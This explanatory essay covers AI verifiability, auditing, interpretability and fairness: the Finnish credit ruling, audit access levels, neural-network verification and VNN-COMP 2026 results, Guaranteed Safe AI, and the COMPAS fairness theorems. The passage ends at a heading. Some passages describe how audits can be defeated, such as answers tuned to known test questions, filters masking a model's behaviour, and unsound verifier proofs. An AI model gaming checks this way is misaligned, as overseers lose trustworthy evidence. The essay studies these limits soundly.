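# Verifiable, auditable, interpretable and unbiased AI: the requirements, the methods and the gap in deployed systems

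## What verifiable, auditable, interpretable and unbiased mean

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies call for AI systems to be verifiable, auditable, interpretable and unbiased. Ethics guidelines and laws such as the EU AI Act usually group these properties under "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI. A system is verifiable if someone can check the developer's claims about it, auditable if an outsider can do the checking, interpretable if a person can understand the reasons for its outputs, and unbiased if it treats groups of people acceptably. Having one of these properties implies very little about whether a system has the others.

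### The four demands

Strictly speaking, "verifiable" describes a claim about an AI system that is precise enough for someone other than the system's maker to check against evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) lists sample promises a developer could make, including one to follow the data-usage protocols it has specified and another to act in line with society's interests. An outsider with the protocols and the access logs could detect a breach of the first promise, but no log would show whether the developer had served society's interests. Computer scientists also use the word in a stricter sense, for formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must or must not do) for every input in a stated range. Most claims about AI can be checked only against weaker evidence, which makes them more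 or less likely to be true without proving them.

A claim made precise enough to check may be narrower than the one the public hears. Suppose a developer promises to keep user data private and backs the promise with differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains, the technique only limits how much an observer can learn about whether a given person's record was in the dataset, and a "privacy budget" sets that limit. Users may well have understood the promise more broadly. The privacy budget is also an example of a chosen parameter, a setting that a technical method needs but that someone has to choose, because the mathematics does not determine the right value.

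An audit is a structured, independent check of a system or organisation against stated claims, standards or laws. Auditability consists of the records, access and design features that make an audit possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency and explainability. In the paper, a system is transparent if information about its design, data and use is available, and explainable if people can understand that information. An auditable system may be neither. For example, a lender can keep its model secret from the public but open its code and logs to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement, and the inspector can measure how the model behaves without working out how it arrives at its scores.

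The obstacles to auditing are only partly technical. Verma and colleagues point to missing tools and metrics, regulations too abstract to apply, and development teams that regard documentation as slow and optional. If nobody records a decision about training data, an auditor cannot reconstruct it later. Companies audit themselves, but outsiders trust these internal audits less, partly because companies rarely share the results.

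Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. It may be wrong, and its faithfulness is how well it matches the real causes of the output. Usage of these terms varies. The EU expert group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) reserves "explainability" for systems that non-experts can follow, while "interpretability" requires only that an outside observer can find meaning in some element of the system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* attributes the lack of a precise definition to the variety of people asking. A regulator wants to know how a model behaves across all its inputs, while a rejected applicant wants to know about one application. The same report warns that a clear but misleading explanation can create unwarranted trust, so a readable explanation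 whose faithfulness has not been tested may be worse than none.

The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* defines bias as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". This definition depends mostly on what counts as unfair. A fairness metric is a number comparing how a system treats different groups. A statistician can compute it to several decimal places, but someone must again choose which groups to compare, which outcome to count and how large a gap to tolerate.

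### A loan score and a chatbot

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of missed payments, so the scoring system gave him points for his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, based on how common poor credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The lender didn't ask about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

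This model is about as readable as a model can be. Anyone with the table of points could redo the sum by hand and see which factor led to the rejection. According to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal still found that the practice was "direct multiple discrimination" and threatened the company with a fine of 100,000 euros. The score's simplicity also did little to help the applicant at first. The lender initially told him that its decision required no justification, and an ombudsman had to investigate for more than a year to establish what had happened. In a separate proceeding, a second Finnish authority ordered the company to tell him the logic behind the automated decision, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a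 notice from the EU's data protection board (EDPB).

If the lender had instead published the whole table, any outsider could have verified its claims about the score, audited the arithmetic and seen the reasons for each refusal, but men would still have received fewer points.

Nor did the dispute turn on whether the statistics were accurate. Men in the lender's population did default more often. The tribunal objected to judging a person by the payment record of his groups when the lender had not looked at his own finances, whereas the company's country manager maintained that no outside body should define credit criteria. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial regulator, has since drawn the consequence for banks: they may feed prohibited characteristics into a credit decision only where the law justifies the different treatment. More measurement of the model would not have settled that disagreement,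 because it concerns what a lender may do with a true correlation. (Deleting the gender column does not dispose of the problem, since other inputs can stand in for gender.)

A hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the user cannot see what produced its answers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that a cloud AI service might save money by running a weaker model than the one it advertises. Cryptography can let users check for this. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint that commits it to one particular model. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct without revealing the model's internal numbers. The user's software checks the proof against the fingerprint. A trusted execution environment serves a similar purpose using hardware. A protected part of a chip runs the code in isolation and signs a statement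 of what it ran.

A valid proof of this kind would establish that the advertised model produced the answer. It would not show why the model produced that answer, or whether people who write in a minority dialect get worse advice. The Finnish score was readable but biased, while the chatbot could be provably the right model and still be opaque and possibly biased.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

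The loan score was readable because people had attached every number in it to a named factor. Chatbots and many newer scoring systems use neural networks, where nobody does this.

A neural network is in effect a very long formula. The input, whether a loan application or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The results feed the next layer, and so on, until the last layer yields a score or a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. The weights start out random. Training runs an example through the network, measures the error *L* between the output and the desired one, works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step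 in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. Repeating this procedure over a vast number of examples produces a formula that works, without anyone writing down a rule. A weight of 0.013 deep in the network has no label such as "mother tongue". It typically helps compute answers on many unrelated subjects, and what the network has learned about gender, for example, is likely to be spread across many weights. Someone could therefore read every number in a complete copy of the model and still be unable to say why it refused a loan.

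### What a checker may see

How much an audit can find out depends on the access level, meaning what the checker may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful set of definitions. With black-box access, the checker sends inputs and studies outputs, as any chatbot user can. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its internal activity as it runs, and lets the checker train it further to bring out dormant capabilities. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and its context, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. The decisive evidence in the Finnish case was outside-the-box, since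 it lay in how the lender had built and used its score.

Authors define access labels differently, which can mislead readers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a business that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, each combining a degree of model access with a degree of background information. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's statement that access was "grey-box" unless the auditor also lists what was available.

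Researchers also disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum any audit needs and that it suits AI well, because querying a model thousands of times is easy, the method works regardless of the model's internal design, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover and that ordinary test sets miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, and an outsider cannot tell whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it.

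These positions differ less than they seem to. Testing a model's outputs gives good evidence about its behavior on the inputs tested, but poor evidence about its behavior on other inputs. Casper and colleagues establish which tools auditors can use at each level of access, but how much more auditors find with those tools is a separate, empirical question. The usual objection to deep access is that it would leak trade secrets. In response, they describe an intermediate arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

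### From principles to claims that outsiders can check

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published by an expert group that the European Commission convened, considerably influenced later European rules. It sets out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Auditability falls under accountability, explanation under transparency, and avoiding unfair bias under fairness. Verifiability has no heading of its own, although the robustness requirement includes reproducible results.

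The following year the group turned the requirements into a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, with questions for developers such as whether independent third parties could audit their system. *ALTAI* also acknowledges that the requirements can conflict, and says developers should reason through any trade-off and document it. But it is a self-assessment, so companies answer the questions about their own systems.

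*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, addressed this gap. Dozens of organisations had by then adopted ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a developer followed them. The report observes that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It proposed building an equivalent for AI out of claims that outsiders could test, using a format borrowed from the nuclear and aviation industries, where a safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A lender, for example, might claim that its model ignores mother tongue. The evidence would be the code and the decision logs, and the argument would have to show, among other things, that the code the auditor read is the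 code that produced the decisions.

The report sorts the means of supporting such claims into three groups, with ten recommendations between them:

- **Institutional mechanisms** act on people's incentives. They include third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who discover bias or safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents.
- **Software mechanisms** bear on particular systems: audit trails that log each step of development and operation, research on interpretability, and techniques for training models without exposing personal data.
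- **Hardware mechanisms** concern the machines. Secure chips can attest to what they ran, precise accounting of computing power can expose undeclared work, and public funding for computing would let academics test companies' claims for themselves.

The groups depend on one another. A secure chip can attest that a lender ran program X, but someone still has to read that program and judge it.

The report acknowledges limits to its own programme. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. A score on a safety benchmark can be checked, but a general claim that a system is safe cannot be checked in the same way. A claim that could be checked may also go unchecked because no customer or official asks. And people who do prove a claim false may lack the power to change anything. The report considers this most likely for the marginalised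 groups that AI harms most. This last problem is the most serious for anyone hoping that better tools will be enough, because no improvement in the tools would solve it.

Six years later, Brundage and colleagues add that a company can satisfy every demand for verification by claiming almost nothing, such as that it "thought about safety" before a release. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements. They also want auditors to have access to confidential material and to grade each audit by how much they had to take on trust. Even then, they note, an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its system. In 2022, Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a German white paper, still described many of the available audit tools as research that was not yet ready for practical use.

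### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether AI systems meet the four demands comes from very different kinds of work, and a strong result from one kind may not help answer the question another kind was meant to address.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Does a model meet a given specification for every input in a stated range? Can two definitions of fairness hold at once? | Whether the specification or definition captures what people care about |
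| Engineering measurement | How much time and computing power does a method need on real models? | Whether anyone will bear the cost |
| Controlled experiment | Do people find more faults, or make better decisions, with a tool or an explanation than without it? | Whether the effect survives in ordinary working conditions |
| Outside testing | How does a service in use respond to the inputs a tester chose? | Its response to other inputs, and the causes of what the tester saw |
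| Inspection | What do a company's records, staff and models show to someone allowed inside? | What the company kept back, and what it changed afterwards |
| Legal record | What does the law demand, and what have courts and regulators found? | Harms that never reached a court or regulator |
| Case report | What happened to people when an organisation relied on a system? | How common such outcomes are |

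## Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Statistical testing can only estimate how often a model fails on inputs like the ones tested, and a zero-knowledge proof certifies that a computation took place, but not that it was a good one. Researchers can now formally verify properties of small neural networks and a few medium-sized ones. Chatbots are much harder to verify, partly because of their size and partly because nobody has managed to express most of what people want from them as mathematical properties.

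### From a claim to a proof

A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights, a range of inputs and a specification. It looks for either an input in the range that breaks the specification or a proof that no such input exists.

A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and it computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

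*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The specification is that *y* never exceeds 1. Even if someone tested many inputs and found no violation, one could still exist.

Bound propagation passes the whole input range through the network at once. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two maxima gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to settle the claim. The calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent, so it allows both to equal 1 at the same time, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

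Branch and bound repairs this by splitting the range into cases and bounding each one separately:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0, and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0, and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is again at most 1.

Every possible input falls into one of the two cases, so the claim is proved.

Splitting gets expensive quickly. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before they split. The leading tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never larger than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

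*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel and the claim follows without any split, which is partly luck. In a deeper network, the gaps between the straight lines and the true function add up, and the verifier usually has to split.

A run can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the claim, as it did here. It may find a counterexample. For instance, if the claim had been *y* ≤ 0.9, the inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 would refute it, and anyone could confirm that by running the network on them. Or the verifier may run out of time, which leaves the claim undecided.

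### The radius is a chosen parameter

Much of this research concerns local robustness. The researcher takes one picture that a network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than an amount *ε*, called the radius.

In the small network, whether the claim *y* ≤ 0.5 holds depends on the radius *r*, the most that each input can move from its starting value. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ both start at 0.5, they can differ by at most 2*r*, so *y* is at most 2*r*. The claim therefore holds for *r* = 0.25. It fails for *r* = 0.26, because the inputs 0.76 and 0.24 give *y* = 0.52. A proof for one radius also covers every smaller radius, but it doesn't establish the claim for any larger one.

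No theorem gives the right value of *ε*, so someone has to choose it, as with the privacy budget. Demanding a larger *ε* can reduce both a network's accuracy and the share of its results that can be certified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the latest report on the annual contest for verification tools, gives figures for two networks of the same design. The first, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 (two steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale), classified 84% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66%. For the second, trained for 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Because these are separate networks, the comparison shows the effect of demanding a larger radius, not how one network's guarantee weakens as the radius grows.

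In the contest, the people who propose the test problems choose the radius, often for research reasons. The designers of a power-grid problem adjusted the size of the disturbance and the tolerated violation according to whether a simple attack could easily disprove the claim. This makes the problem an informative test of verifiers, but a grid operator would have to base both values on what the grid can withstand. Another problem, about cameras on indoor robots, uses radii as small as a hundredth of a millimetre of movement.

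Researchers also choose which kinds of input change a proof covers. In *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out that vision research usually considers small changes to pixel values, whereas cameras in use encounter rain, fog and objects that someone has altered. A proof that covers only small pixel changes gives no assurance that a model will handle these conditions.

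### What the tools could prove in 2026

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools the year before. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams picked one with a graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, an input range, a specification and a time limit. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for some of the smallest networks to an average of 20 minutes for the largest.

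The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A single problem set with tiny networks supplied 1,080 of those tasks, and without it the share is 91%. The entrants also voted on which problem sets to include in the main track, so the result is not an estimate of the share of networks in use that a tool could verify.

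The winner's results on some of the problem sets show how uneven the difficulty is. ("Parameters" are the numbers a network learns, mostly its weights.)

| What the networks do | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
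| Classify photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has succeeded on the aircraft problem. When researchers first posed it, runs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks within a time limit of under two minutes per task. On the traffic-sign problem, a verifier found misread signs in 36 of 45 tasks and could not prove any of the 45 safe, which would be useful for a carmaker to know.

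A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks alter only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, yet the winning tool failed to solve 77 of their 200 tasks. These results matter here because chatbots are also transformers. To make verification tractable, the benchmark's designers cut the vision transformers to two or three layers and replaced a standard component.

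Much of the tools' power appears to come from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, produced 544 proofs, while the winner produced 1,982. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, which must account for some of the gap.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the contest's small vision transformers. Some obstacles would remain even with faster tools. Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image, a chatbot generates its reply piece by piece, feeding each piece back into the network. A claim about a whole reply therefore spans hundreds of runs. There is also no obvious radius around a sentence, since changing one word can reverse its meaning.

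The sentence-classifying problem in the table shows how researchers work around this. They took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated many rewordings, and used a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those numbers and asked for a proof that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs. The box will also contain points that match no sentence, and it may miss rewordings that nobody generated. Even so, a verified classifier could be useful as a filter in front of a larger system, as its designers suggest. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper cited by Ladner and colleagues and written by the team behind the tool NeuralSAT, works towards a method for verifying large GPT models themselves.

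### Rounding errors and mistaken verdicts

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every step. The same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines because they add the numbers in a different order. In the small example, the claim *y* ≤ 1 has no slack, since the inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1. With other weights, rounding could push an output just over a limit even though the exact result is within it.

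Earlier editions of the contest handled this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem being solved, since one tool could prove the original claim while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the stated range and recomputed the output with one fixed version of standard software. They accepted the counterexample if the output clearly broke the claim. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking it, they still gave the tool its points but did not penalise tools that had reported a proof. They concede that the fixed software also rounds, so a borderline verdict can still depend on which version is used.

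A proof about the mathematical network carries over to the deployed code only if the claim holds by a margin larger than the rounding error, or if the verifier allows for rounding. PyRAT's developers say their verifier allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. An auditor who receives such a proof should ask which of these conditions applies.

Bugs in the verifiers are probably the more serious worry. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the verifier that issued it. The contest has no independent list of right answers for most tasks, so a false proof is detected only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one such answer. On the vision transformers, a tool called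 ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, far more than the winner, but a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%, because the people who set that problem had already removed most pictures with a known counterexample.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It settled 3,108 tasks without a single penalised answer, but its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", and it would be odd to rest a safety claim on it unless something else checked its work. In the long term, the organisers plan to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it step by step. Such a checker can be very short, which makes it far easier to trust than the tool that found the proof.

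### Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs described so far mostly concern a network's outputs. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call for guarantees about how those outputs affect the world. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in safety-critical AI, because testers may miss failures that an attacker later finds.

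"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes equipping an AI system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be an outright proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper also says that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

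The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so it need not analyse the AI system itself. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier has to prove that the new program does the same as the old one. Because the proof is about the programs, it doesn't have to account for the model's billions of parameters. This seems to me the most promising part of the proposal, though it works only when one can prove something about the output.

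A safety proof made relative to a world model applies to reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. The paper notes that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that guarantee falls to about 37%. VNN-COMP includes a small example of the same dependence. One problem set asks for proofs that a controller keeps a drone stable, but it uses a small neural network in place of the drone's physics, so the proofs apply only to that simplified model.

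Dalrymple and colleagues make two fair replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that accurate enough models must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans. This is less convincing, since a system might predict people well without anyone having a model that a human could inspect or a verifier could handle. For human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of things people might do and requiring safety in every case, but a verifier will be able to approve fewer actions as the set grows.

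### The specification problem

The most common objection to the programme is that nobody can write the specification for "harmless" or "honest". Dalrymple and colleagues describe the difficulty themselves. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

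Honesty raises the same problem. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines dishonesty as a system stating something it assesses to be false. Researchers can sometimes work out what a model assesses to be true. Where they cannot, the document calls honesty "operationally undefined", and a verifier has nothing to check. More generally, Alur and colleagues argue that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these can rarely be written as a formula. Context also matters, because a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

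A developer might substitute something measurable, such as the absence of certain words. But a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure. The specification could also be learned from examples of human judgement, but even unlimited data may fit several different accounts of what people want, and the learned specification is typically another network that nobody can interpret.

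Dalrymple and colleagues' strongest reply is that many valuable specifications are narrow. Engineers could aim for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. They also reply that it can help to specify the whole system instead of its parts. No one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every picture, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. Both replies replace "harmless" with narrower properties, so the objection still largely holds for general-purpose chatbots. One of the paper's own examples shows the difficulty. Its specification for a medical AI calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, but this is a goal written in English that a verifier could not yet use.

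Proponents also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the problem is not unique to their method. That is true, but the problem is more serious for a method whose main attraction is certainty. A proof that a system meets a bad specification can still be valid, and people may trust it more than they would trust a test result.

Finally, they reply that better AI will help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate versions disagree. This is plausible, but a person would still have to decide which version gave the right answer in each case. An explicit specification at least lets outsiders and regulators argue about that decision.

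The *Singapore Consensus*, which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. It adds that continued work may help, and lists approaches such as proving that AI-written code, or the measures that contain a model, meet a precise specification. VNN-COMP 2026 does not change this conclusion, because its largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

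The 2026 contest widened what people can ask a verifier to prove by introducing a new version of the standard specification language, which 24 problem sets in the main track now use. Unlike the old version, it can express claims that involve running the same network twice, such as "two loan applicants who differ only in mother tongue get the same score". A verifier could prove or disprove that claim for a small scoring model, but it could not determine whether identical scores for such pairs are enough to make the lender fair.

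## Mathematical limits on fairness and the choices they leave

Statisticians have several ways to check whether a scoring system treats two groups alike. Each sounds reasonable, but in most real populations no system can pass all of them at once. The proofs are short and undisputed, but people disagree about which checks to prioritize, and they can't settle that with mathematics.

### Five ways to compare two groups

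The common fairness metrics compare ratios of four counts between groups. For a tool that flags some criminal defendants as high-risk, a true positive (TP) is a person it flagged who later reoffended, and a false positive (FP) is a person it flagged who did not. A false negative (FN) is a person it did not flag who reoffended, and a true negative (TN) is a person it did not flag who did not reoffend.

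| Fairness metric | What must be equal across groups | Meaning for defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | The tool flags the same share of each group |
| Equal false positive rates | FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | People who do not reoffend run the same risk of a flag |
| Equal false negative rates | FNR = FN / (FN + TP) | The tool misses the same share of reoffenders |
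| Equal predictive value | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is right equally often |
| Calibration | P(reoffends, given score *s*), for every *s* | The same score means the same risk |

Which fairness metric matters most depends on a person's role. A judge needs equal predictive value, so that a "high-risk" label means the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate. Demographic parity does not depend on who reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

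A calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values for different groups, because "high-risk" covers a range of scores. If most of the flagged people in one group scored 9 out of 10, and most of those in the other scored 5, a flag will be right more often for the first group.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years. The tool made mistakes at roughly the same overall rate for Black and white defendants, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring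 system*, but the kinds of mistake differed. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be rated low-risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, arguing that high-risk ratings proved correct about equally often for both races.

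Chouldechova checked both claims on 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found both correct. Predictive values were about equal at any cut-off of 4 or higher, while false positive and false negative rates differed at all cut-offs. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

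### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions. Take a group of *N* people of whom a share *p*, the base rate, reoffends. The tool catches all the reoffenders except those it misses, so

TP = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR)

The predictive value fixes how many false positives come with each true positive:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing FP by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

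FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors match and the first does not, so the false positive rates must differ. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 400 | 160 |
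| Reoffend, but the tool misses them | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, and the tool leaves them alone | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The tool performs equally well in both groups, but it is four times as likely to flag a person who will not reoffend if that person belongs to the group with the higher base rate.

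Someone could insist on equal false positive rates, but the formula shows the tradeoffs. Lowering the false positive rate in the 50% group to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 raises the FNR to 0.8, so the tool would miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders. Raising the false positive rate in the 20% group to 20% with its FNR unchanged would flag 120 more people who do not reoffend, and only half of the people flagged in that group would then be reoffenders.

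Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal positive predictive values (PPV) cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In her data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. The formula allows one unusual exception, when every flag is correct. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

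*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem about the scores themselves, with no cut-off. The three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

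A few lines of algebra show why. Let *y* be the average score of reoffenders and *x* the average score of everyone else, with scores running from 0 to 1. In a calibrated system the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

With a base rate of 50% this gives *x* = 1 − *y*, and with 20% it gives *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Both can hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human experts.

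### Three replies

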